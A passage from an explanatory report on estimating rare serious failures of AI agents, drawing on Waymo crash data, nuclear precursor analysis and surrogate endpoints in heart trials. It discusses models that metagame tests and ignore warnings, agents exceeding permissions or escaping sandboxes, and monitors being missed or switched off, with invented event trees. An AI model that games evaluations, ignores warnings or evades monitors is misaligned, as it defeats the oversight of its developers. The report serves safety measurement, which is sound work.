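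It is harder to build a test that an agent can't distinguish from real use. A replayed coding session may need hundreds of tool responses, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used a language model to simulate the tool responses. When the simulator had only basic information, a GPT‑5.4 judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

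This is an improvement, but it shows only that GPT‑5.4 could not tell the difference. A more capable model might notice inconsistencies that GPT‑5.4 missed. This part of the study used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Replaying GPT‑5.4's sessions with GPT‑5.4 tested the simulation and gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. The paper also forecasts rates for the newer GPT‑5.5 in this setting, but gives no real rates to compare them with.

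A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse in the test than in real use. At OpenAI, the models prone to metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in tests. OpenAI suggests that this is partly because of what the model thinks the test is for. For example, an agent warned not to touch a folder might decide that the test measures persistence and treat the warning as an obstacle, whereas it might stop if the folder belonged to a real customer.

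If this explanation is right, a developer can't correct test results by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error could go in either direction. Such tests can still rank models correctly. Suppose two models ignore warnings in 30% and 10% of test cases, but in only 6% and 2% of real ones. Both test rates are five times too high, but they still show which model is safer. But to predict the number of ignored warnings next year, the developer would need to know that the factor of five will stay the same. It may change because the amount of metagaming changes. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during some of the training meant to make o3 and later models more capable.

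### From the next few weeks to later years

The GPT‑5.4 forecast covered days 7 to 21 after release. The study supports short forecasts like this one, for behaviours common enough to measure, when people use the new model much as they used the old one. The same method can't produce a five-year forecast, because the new model has to write the replies in a replay, and the models of 2031 do not exist yet.

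A board that wants a longer forecast would have to extrapolate from past models' rates, but the production rates in the appendix to the paper by Williams and colleagues suggest that this would have worked badly even over seven months.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT‑5 | GPT‑5.1 | GPT‑5.2 | GPT‑5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
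| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Of the nine kinds of disallowed content with figures for all four models, only three moved in the same direction at every release. The rate of violent content rose each time, while the rates for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing fell. The rate of sexual content fell from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1 but doubled over the next two releases, so extrapolating from the first change would have wrongly predicted a further fall. Some of this movement was not caused by differences between the models. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release.

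Users will also give later models different work. Once agents can manage a company's servers, customers will ask them to, but last year's conversations will contain few such requests to replay. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Longer tasks create a related problem, because the main study graded one reply at a time. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its permissions at each step. Over a run of 500 steps, its chance of exceeding them at least once is about 5%, if the steps are independent. They may well not be, since an agent that has failed repeatedly may try things it would not have tried at the beginning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the long-running model that OpenAI paused had failed in new ways that the company's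 existing pre-release evaluations had not captured.

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a replay. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### When risk is low because the model is weak

A more capable model may succeed more often when it tries something harmful, so even a perfect forecast of how often the next model will try would not be enough to predict how much harm it will do. It therefore matters whether the risk from today's models is low because they rarely try or because they usually fail.

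METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered this question for Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed the company's August report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. According to Diario TI, the review concluded that risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards. It reportedly found areas with reduced monitoring, simple ways to switch monitoring off, and human review that ran days behind.

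The reason behind a measured rate matters. In a made-up example, agents at each of two companies make 10 serious break-in attempts per million sessions, and the outcome today is the same.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in attempts per million sessions | 10 | 10 |
| Share the agent has the skill to complete | 1% | 50% |
| Share of those that safeguards stop | 50% | 99% |
| Successful break-ins per million sessions | 0.05 | 0.05 |

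Now both companies release a model that has the skill to complete every attempt. If attempts and safeguards stay the same, successful break-ins rise a hundredfold at Company A, to 5 per million sessions, and double at Company B, to 0.1 per million. A monitor that counts attempts would show no change at either company. Company A's earlier rate was low because its model lacked skill, which its engineers are working to improve. Company B still has to check that its safeguards hold against the stronger model, which it can do by having people or other agents try to get past them.

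In its August report, Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that hidden severe misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This assumes that what held for the earlier models still holds, an assumption statisticians call transportability. Anthropic acknowledges some of this uncertainty, listing among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

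In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. An assurance based on what models can't do goes out of date sooner when the models improve faster.

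## Estimating rare, serious failures from few or no cases

A developer whose agents have never caused a serious failure still has to estimate how often they might. A clean record puts an upper limit on the rate, though often a loose one. Analysts can sometimes get a better estimate by studying milder harm, inputs that nearly produced a failure, or accidents that almost happened.

### The rule of three

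Let p be the chance that one agent run causes a serious failure. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them cause none is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought it to doctors' attention. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

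If 100,000 agent runs produce no serious failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, the next 10 million runs would produce about 300 serious failures.

| Failures per run | Chance of none in 100,000 runs | Expected failures in the next 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 100 |
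| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 300 |

The clean record rules out failure rates much higher than the one in the last row, but it does little to distinguish among the other three. The developer would need 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to 1 in 10 million.

Even the bound of 300 failures is too low if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 100,000 runs consist of 500 tasks, each repeated 200 times, and that whether an agent fails seriously depends entirely on the task. The developer has then made only 500 independent trials, and the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. Ten million runs on new tasks of the same kind could include 60,000 failures. Real runs probably fall between these extremes, since repeating a task gives some new information but less than trying a new one.

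Model updates also weaken the bound. If the 100,000 runs were spread equally over four models, only 25,000 tested the current one, so its bound is 12 in 100,000, or 1,200 failures in 10 million runs. The next model has no runs yet. Missed failures weaken the bound too, because if the monitor catches only 60% of serious failures and detects none in all 100,000 runs, the bound is 5 in 100,000 instead of 3.

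The rule can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the problem gets worse when people combine several such bounds. For example, a developer might check 100,000 runs for ten kinds of serious failure, find none, and add ten bounds of 3 in 100,000 to get 30 in 100,000. But since the same runs contained none of the ten kinds of failure, the bound for all ten together is still 3 in 100,000.

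Upper bounds can also mislead when safeguards are compared. If an old safeguard has run a million times without failure and a new one 10,000 times, their upper bounds differ by a factor of 100. A board that compared the bounds would reject the new safeguard just because it had been run fewer times. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious bounds can backfire when they are used in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty. If the previous model failed twice in two million similar runs, one in a million is a reasonable starting estimate for its successor, and 100,000 runs without failure barely change that estimate. This is more informative than the rule of three, but it depends on the two models being alike.

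### The record of self-driving cars

Among AI systems, self-driving cars have the best long-run data on physical harm. In 2016, when hardly any of that data existed, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles of driving it would take to show that the cars were safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to do so. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

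Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). That is less than half the distance in RAND's easiest case. But injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers could learn about them much sooner.

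*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) reported no injuries in the first million miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as about 3 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark in a later Waymo study was 2.80, so the first million miles were not quite enough to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

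That later study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark. That is about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but if Waymo's cars had been only as safe as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer would have been a few in a million.

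The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the record to 56.7 million miles. It showed 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. This allows a rough test of whether milder harm predicts worse harm. The reduction in all injury crashes at 7 million miles was also 85%, so it would have correctly forecast the reduction in serious ones.

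This is only one comparison, though, and it was made in hindsight. The choice of early measure also mattered. In the 7-million-mile study, the reduction in police-reported crashes was only a little over half, so a forecast based on them would have been too pessimistic. Injury crashes may have worked better because they are closer to the outcome. A car that brakes earlier and hits things more slowly will cause fewer of both bruises and broken bones, whereas many police-reported crashes are scrapes in which speed hardly matters.

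Waymo now puts its rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. At those rates, human drivers would have about 21 such crashes in 100 million miles and Waymo's cars would have one. With only one crash, the true rate would be very uncertain. It could easily be five times higher, though that would still be well below the human rate. The fleet's safety relative to human drivers is therefore much clearer than its absolute rate of serious crashes.

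Developers of AI agents have no comparable benchmark. Police forces and insurers have counted road injuries for decades, but nobody knows how often human programmers break into other companies' networks per million working hours. Agent developers also lack an agreed measure of exposure as good as the mile. Waymo's software changed during these years too, so the totals cover a series of systems. Those systems all did much the same job on public roads, but successive agents may not do the same job as each other.

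### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The rule of three treats all runs without a failure alike, even if some came close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to measure how close. A language model's replies vary between attempts, so a query it refuses once has some small chance of succeeding on another attempt. The team calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that the model refused in a test might have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the first would worry a developer much more.

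At deployment, much of the danger comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them. To estimate how bad they will be, the team uses extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size. Engineers use it to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

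The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test. If the tail of the distribution has the expected shape, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. The team fits a straight line to the ten points and extends it to rarer queries.

This means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 exponent of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and −1.8 at 100,000.

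| Queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolated |

The test of 1,000 queries would very probably have produced no bad replies, so a developer who only counted failures would have seen nothing wrong.

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling millions of responses to each request would have taken far too much computation. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, they could instead directly calculate its chance of producing one particular harmful sentence. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000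 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Many of those misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

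The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when users send each query once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If ten million queries each have a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

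Another experiment was closer to misalignment. The team wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. This is a modest advantage, and choosing an answer on a questionnaire is quite different from taking the action.

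All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, but real attackers study what works and change their approach. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries show the shape of the tail. Those queries can help to predict more extreme cases of the same kind, but not failures with a different cause. For example, an agent might behave well in every ordinary setting and fail seriously only when somebody gives it an administrator's password. If no test query includes such a password, extrapolation will not reveal that failure.

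The experiments went up to 500,000 queries, whereas deployed models receive billions a day. The team expects the method to extend further, but checking this directly would be too expensive. Long agent runs would be harder to assess. They can end badly in many ways, so a developer couldn't just calculate the probability of a single sentence, and estimating a one-in-a-million chance of failure by repetition would take millions of runs for each task.

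### Precursors in nuclear power

Because serious accidents are rare, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since 1979 studied precursors, which are events that could have become serious accidents if further barriers had failed. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the programme to a 1978 review committee, which recommended analysing such events, and to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor's core.

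For each event, analysts use an event tree to estimate how likely it was to end in core damage. The tree is a diagram that starts with what went wrong and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. For example, a storm might cut off a plant's outside power, and one of its two emergency generators might fail to start. The analyst doesn't multiply by the probabilities of these two failures, because both have already happened. If the second generator would fail 5% of the time, a steam-driven backup pump 2% of the time, and the crew's attempt to restore power in time 10% of the time, the chance of core damage is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Each figure has to be the chance that its barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed.

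The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the basic threshold for a precursor at a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, with a higher threshold for some events that trip a reactor. The threshold for a "significant" event is one in a thousand. In a significant event at the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer fault during a storm cut off outside power, and a faulty breaker kept an emergency generator from supplying its circuits for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. Analysts also look for separate faults that occurred at the same time, since a broken pump is much more dangerous while its backup is under repair.

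The total risk from a year's precursors can depend almost entirely on one of them, as in this invented year.

| Number of precursors | Accident probability of each | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0040 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 94.8% |

The sum, about 0.106, is the number of accidents to expect from these 20 events. If the industry prevented the 15 smallest, the number of precursors would fall by three quarters and the expected number of accidents by 1.4%. The sum also depends heavily on the probability the analyst assigns to the largest event. If that were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the sum would be about 0.016.

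Events as bad as the largest in the table have occurred. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts three with a probability above 0.1 between 1969 and 2005, including the Browns Ferry fire. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows the same pattern in less extreme form, with two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounting for about 65% of the total risk.

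Risk can also fall without precursors becoming rarer. Sattison reports 169 precursors for the eleven years to 1979 and 58 for the next two, but the estimated frequency of severe core damage dropped from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. He attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection, and failures that were less often linked. He also warns against inferring long-run trends from the precursor reports, because the criteria and models changed repeatedly.

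The NRC uses the programme to find weak barriers as well as to estimate total risk. The 74 precursors were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but 16 from the last three years involved failures of emergency diesel generators, which equalled the record for a three-year period. An inspector can act on that without knowing the total risk precisely. Accident data can hardly test the estimate of total risk, because Three Mile Island is the only US commercial power plant accident with severe core damage since 1969, when the precursor reports' coverage begins.

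### What an AI precursor programme would need

An AI developer could draw an event tree for an agent that escapes its sandbox. In an invented example, the monitor misses 35% of escapes, staff fail to stop the agent in time after 10% of alarms, and an agent that nobody stops breaks into another company's network 20% of the time. The chance that nobody stops the agent is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.42, so an escape has about an 8% chance of ending in a break-in. If the monitor is switched off, as OpenAI's misalignment monitors were during its July 2026 evaluations, that chance rises to 20%, but a count of escapes would not reflect the difference.

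The developer first has to decide which accident the tree leads to. Core damage is a fairly clear endpoint, but "serious failure" could mean a break-in, a large fraud or help with a weapon, and each needs its own tree. The developer also has to record the state of every safeguard at the time of the event, including which were off or under repair. Incident reports usually describe what the agent did and how the company responded, but leave out much of this information.

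Estimating how often the barriers fail would be harder for AI than for nuclear plants. Nuclear operators test the same kinds of pump and generator thousands of times. An AI developer can stage escapes and count how many its monitor and staff catch, but it has to repeat the tests for each new model. Unlike a storm, an agent can also look for weak points in the barriers.

Safeguards may fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of escapes, and their misses are independent, 1% of escapes get past both. But if the monitors use similar language models and the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both, five times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Staged tests should therefore measure how often the second monitor catches what the first one missed.

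Precursor analysis depends on events being reported. American nuclear plants must report every loss of a safety function, and inspectors work permanently on site, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. The European rules concern "serious incidents", a narrower category than the faults and near misses a precursor programme needs. Wei and Heim note that voluntary public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. They add that a regulator may receive fewer reports if it wants both to learn from them and to punish the companies involved.

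Even without a law, developers could start publishing estimates of how close each case came to serious harm and which barriers stopped it. OpenAI and Anthropic already investigate individual cases in detail, and each could publish its estimates with a description of the case. Outsiders would have good reason to dispute the first estimates, but they could at least see the assumptions behind them.

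### Whether fewer small incidents mean fewer large ones

Many companies skip this analysis and try to reduce small incidents, expecting serious ones to fall in proportion. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, who claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing the accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

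Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of Heinrich's best-known critics, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the 300 to 29 to 1 ratio because the original records have not survived. Even if the ratio was right, it would only describe how often each outcome occurred, and it wouldn't show that preventing some of the 300 will prevent the one. In later editions, Heinrich described the 330 accidents as being "of the same kind", but many users of the triangle dropped that restriction. Without it, paper cuts and falls from scaffolding count toward the same company total, even though better gloves won't prevent falls.

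According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell by a third between 2009 and 2023, from 3.6 to 2.4 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. If deaths were a fixed proportion of injuries, as a simple triangle assumes, that rate would also have fallen by about a third. Changes in reporting and in the mix of jobs may explain part of the difference.

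Findings like this led researchers to study serious injuries and fatalities separately. Martin and Black, in *Preventing Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2015), describe research with several large companies in which only about a fifth of recordable injuries had the potential to kill or permanently disable someone. A company could therefore cut its injuries substantially by working on the other four fifths, with little effect on deaths. The researchers recommended tracking the injuries that had this potential, including those that turned out to be slight. This resembles precursor analysis, but uses a judgement of what could have happened instead of an event tree.

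Some evidence also supports Heinrich. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency. Small events there seem to have had much the same causes as large ones, so it made sense to learn from near misses. The comparison doesn't show whether small events are numerous or few.

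In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether small events predict large ones at airlines. For each major US carrier, they compared the rate of non-fatal incidents and accidents from January 1990 to March 1996 with the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. The correlations were all slightly negative, from −0.10 for incidents alone to −0.34 for serious accidents. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

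This is weaker evidence against the triangle than it seems. Barnett and Wang also calculated that chance could plausibly explain the differences in death risk among the large established airlines, which had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others, but a single carrier would do as badly by luck alone about one time in nine. If the airlines were really about equally safe, nothing could have predicted which of them would have more deaths, and we would expect correlations near zero. The doubling of reported incidents could partly reflect better reporting. The comparison shows that a passenger could not have used incident rates to choose a safer airline, which was Barnett and Wang's main concern. They still thought that safety staff should study every incident.

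Investigations after an accident usually make small events look more predictive than they are. When a storage tank explodes, investigators often find several warnings in its history. But the tanks that did not explode may have had just as many, and nobody searched their records. An AI developer that finds odd behaviour in the logs from before a serious failure should count how often the same behaviour appeared in runs that ended well.

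Small incidents can be used to estimate the rate of serious ones only where the two share causes. Waymo's injury crashes probably met this condition, because the same late braking or misjudged turn can cause a light injury or a severe one. Whether AI agents' incidents meet it will depend on the kind of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer records 1,000 small incidents a year, 900 because agents misread instructions and 100 because they try to get round access restrictions. If all its serious failures come from the second cause, only those 100 incidents can help estimate how often serious failures will occur.

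| Change | Small incidents | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Unchanged |
| Misreadings halved | 550 | Unchanged |
| Attempts to get round restrictions halved | 950 | Halved, if other conditions stay the same |

Halving the misreadings cuts small incidents by 45% but doesn't change the serious risk. Halving the attempts to get around restrictions cuts small incidents by only 5%, a drop that ordinary monthly variation could easily hide. To detect this more important improvement, the developer would have to sort its small incidents by cause before counting them.

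## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-run outcome

A measure that correlates with serious outcomes can still mislead people who use it to choose an intervention. The best-known example comes from heart medicine. Many heart attack survivors have extra, mistimed beats in the heart's lower chambers, and these beats are a risk factor for sudden death. Some drugs suppress the beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to test this.

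### Drugs that improved the heartbeat and raised mortality

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a trial in patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild or no symptoms. In a preliminary stage, doctors looked for a drug that worked for each patient, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. They were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. Every patient in the main trial had therefore already improved on the short-term measure while taking a drug.

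By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited had reached that stage. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

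Patients on the drugs died about 2.5 times as often as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued with moricizine under a revised protocol, but stopped that trial early too because of excess deaths.

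Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor who watched only the heartbeat and these non-fatal events would have thought the treatment was working.

The trial revealed the harm quickly because death was fairly common even among patients on placebo. If deaths had been a hundred times rarer, the trial would have needed about 145,000 patients to show the same relative increase as clearly. Serious failures of AI agents are probably closer to that lower rate, so a developer could keep a harmful intervention for years without noticing the harm.

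### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To make this usable he gave a working criterion: for patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. With A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, a simplified version is:

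P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Prentice's own version uses the rate at which the outcome occurs over time and the surrogate's whole history up to that point. For an outcome that either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't, the simplified criterion implies:

P(Y = 1 | A) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s | A), summed over all values s

The treatment appears only in the last factor, so it can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. Prentice also requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome.

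The heart drugs could not have met this criterion. It requires a patient with two extra beats an hour on flecainide to have the same risk of death as a patient with the same number and no drug. The drugs reduced extra beats, and fewer extra beats go with a lower risk, so patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo, but they did not.

For an AI developer, the criterion would mean that a model with a 1% flag rate causes the same number of serious failures whether it reached 1% through a new training method or always had that rate. A correlation across past models can't establish this, because none of those models had the new training.

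A surrogate is valid only for particular interventions. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when doctors compare blood-pressure drugs, Prentice writes, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs, which can prevent heart disease by another path. Similarly, the flag rate might be a fair way to compare two sets of instructions about access restrictions. It would be useless for judging a stronger sandbox, which prevents break-ins without changing how often agents attempt them.

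Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criterion, because the surrogate must have exactly the same relation to the outcome under every treatment. He pointed to a large heart-disease trial in which the treated group improved its blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that benefits may take years to arrive and may never make up for the earlier damage. An AI company could have the same problem if its agents leaked passwords last year. Better behaviour this year would lower the flag rate, but intruders could still use the passwords.

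### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for the kind of reversal seen in the heart trial. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, identified three ways this can happen.

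The treatment may affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose a company has 10 serious incidents a year and a flag rate of 3%, and its past data link each percentage point of flag rate to two serious incidents a year. It then releases a patch that trains agents to abandon a blocked task and clean up their temporary files. Agents now misbehave less often, and the flag rate falls to 1%. From the past data, the company predicts four fewer incidents a year. But the remaining failures leave fewer traces, so staff discover them later, after minor problems have become serious, which adds six incidents a year.

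| | Flag rate | Serious incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 3% | 10 |
| Forecast from past data | 1% | 6 |
| After the patch | 1% | 12 |

On net, incidents rise by two a year. The past relation may have held for every earlier change the company made, but none of those changes affected how easily staff could see a failure. Prentice's criterion fails here because a flag rate of 1% used to mean six incidents a year and now means twelve. The company can't tell this from the flag rate alone, but it could find out by staging failures before and after the patch and timing how long staff take to notice them.

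The heart drugs probably did harm in this way. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, so the drugs may have caused fatal arrhythmias while suppressing minor ones, although the investigators could not establish the mechanism.

A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can also make the surrogate look more useful than it is. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. If a new home page gets people to watch an extra hour a week, they still have no more free time, so a forecast based on viewing will overstate how many stay.

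For AI agents, the common cause of flags and serious failures might be how complicated a customer's systems are. Suppose customers with simple systems have a flag rate of 1% and one serious failure per million sessions, while customers with complicated systems have a flag rate of 5% and five serious failures per million. The company then stops agents from repeating failed commands, which had triggered many of the flags, and the second group's flag rate falls to 1%. Someone comparing the two groups would predict that the second group's failures will fall from five per million to one. But its systems are as complicated as before, so there may still be five. There could even be more, because people used to review each flagged session and sometimes found a real problem.

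Adding more short-term measures only partly helps. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* that Prentice's criterion requires that the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate and that no unobserved common cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome. A larger set of measures makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but there can still be an unrecorded common cause.

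The surrogate may also improve only in cases where it matters little. In another of Bibaut and colleagues' streaming examples, a change gets loyal subscribers to watch much more but puts off subscribers who were already likely to cancel. Total viewing rises, but more people leave. An update to an AI agent could have a similar effect if it improved routine office work but made the agent slightly more reckless when managing servers. The table assumes that every flag is a real case, and that serious damage results from one flagged case in 10,000 in office work and one in 100 on servers.

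| Per 100,000 sessions | Flags before | Flags after | Serious failures before | Serious failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (90,000 sessions) | 1,800 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Server management (10,000 sessions) | 200 | 300 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2.18 | 3.09 |

Flags fall by 40% while serious failures rise by about 42%. A developer can guard against this by reporting the two kinds of work separately, if it knows in advance which kind is dangerous.

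*Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the definitions statisticians have proposed. With a surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion, it can occur when we look only at the surrogate's average. Suppose a customer's yearly failures depend entirely on its flag rate, with one failure at 1%, four at 2% and 36 at 6%. Ten customers at 2% have 40 failures in total. If a change moves nine of them to 1% and the tenth to 6%, the average flag rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but total failures rise to 45.

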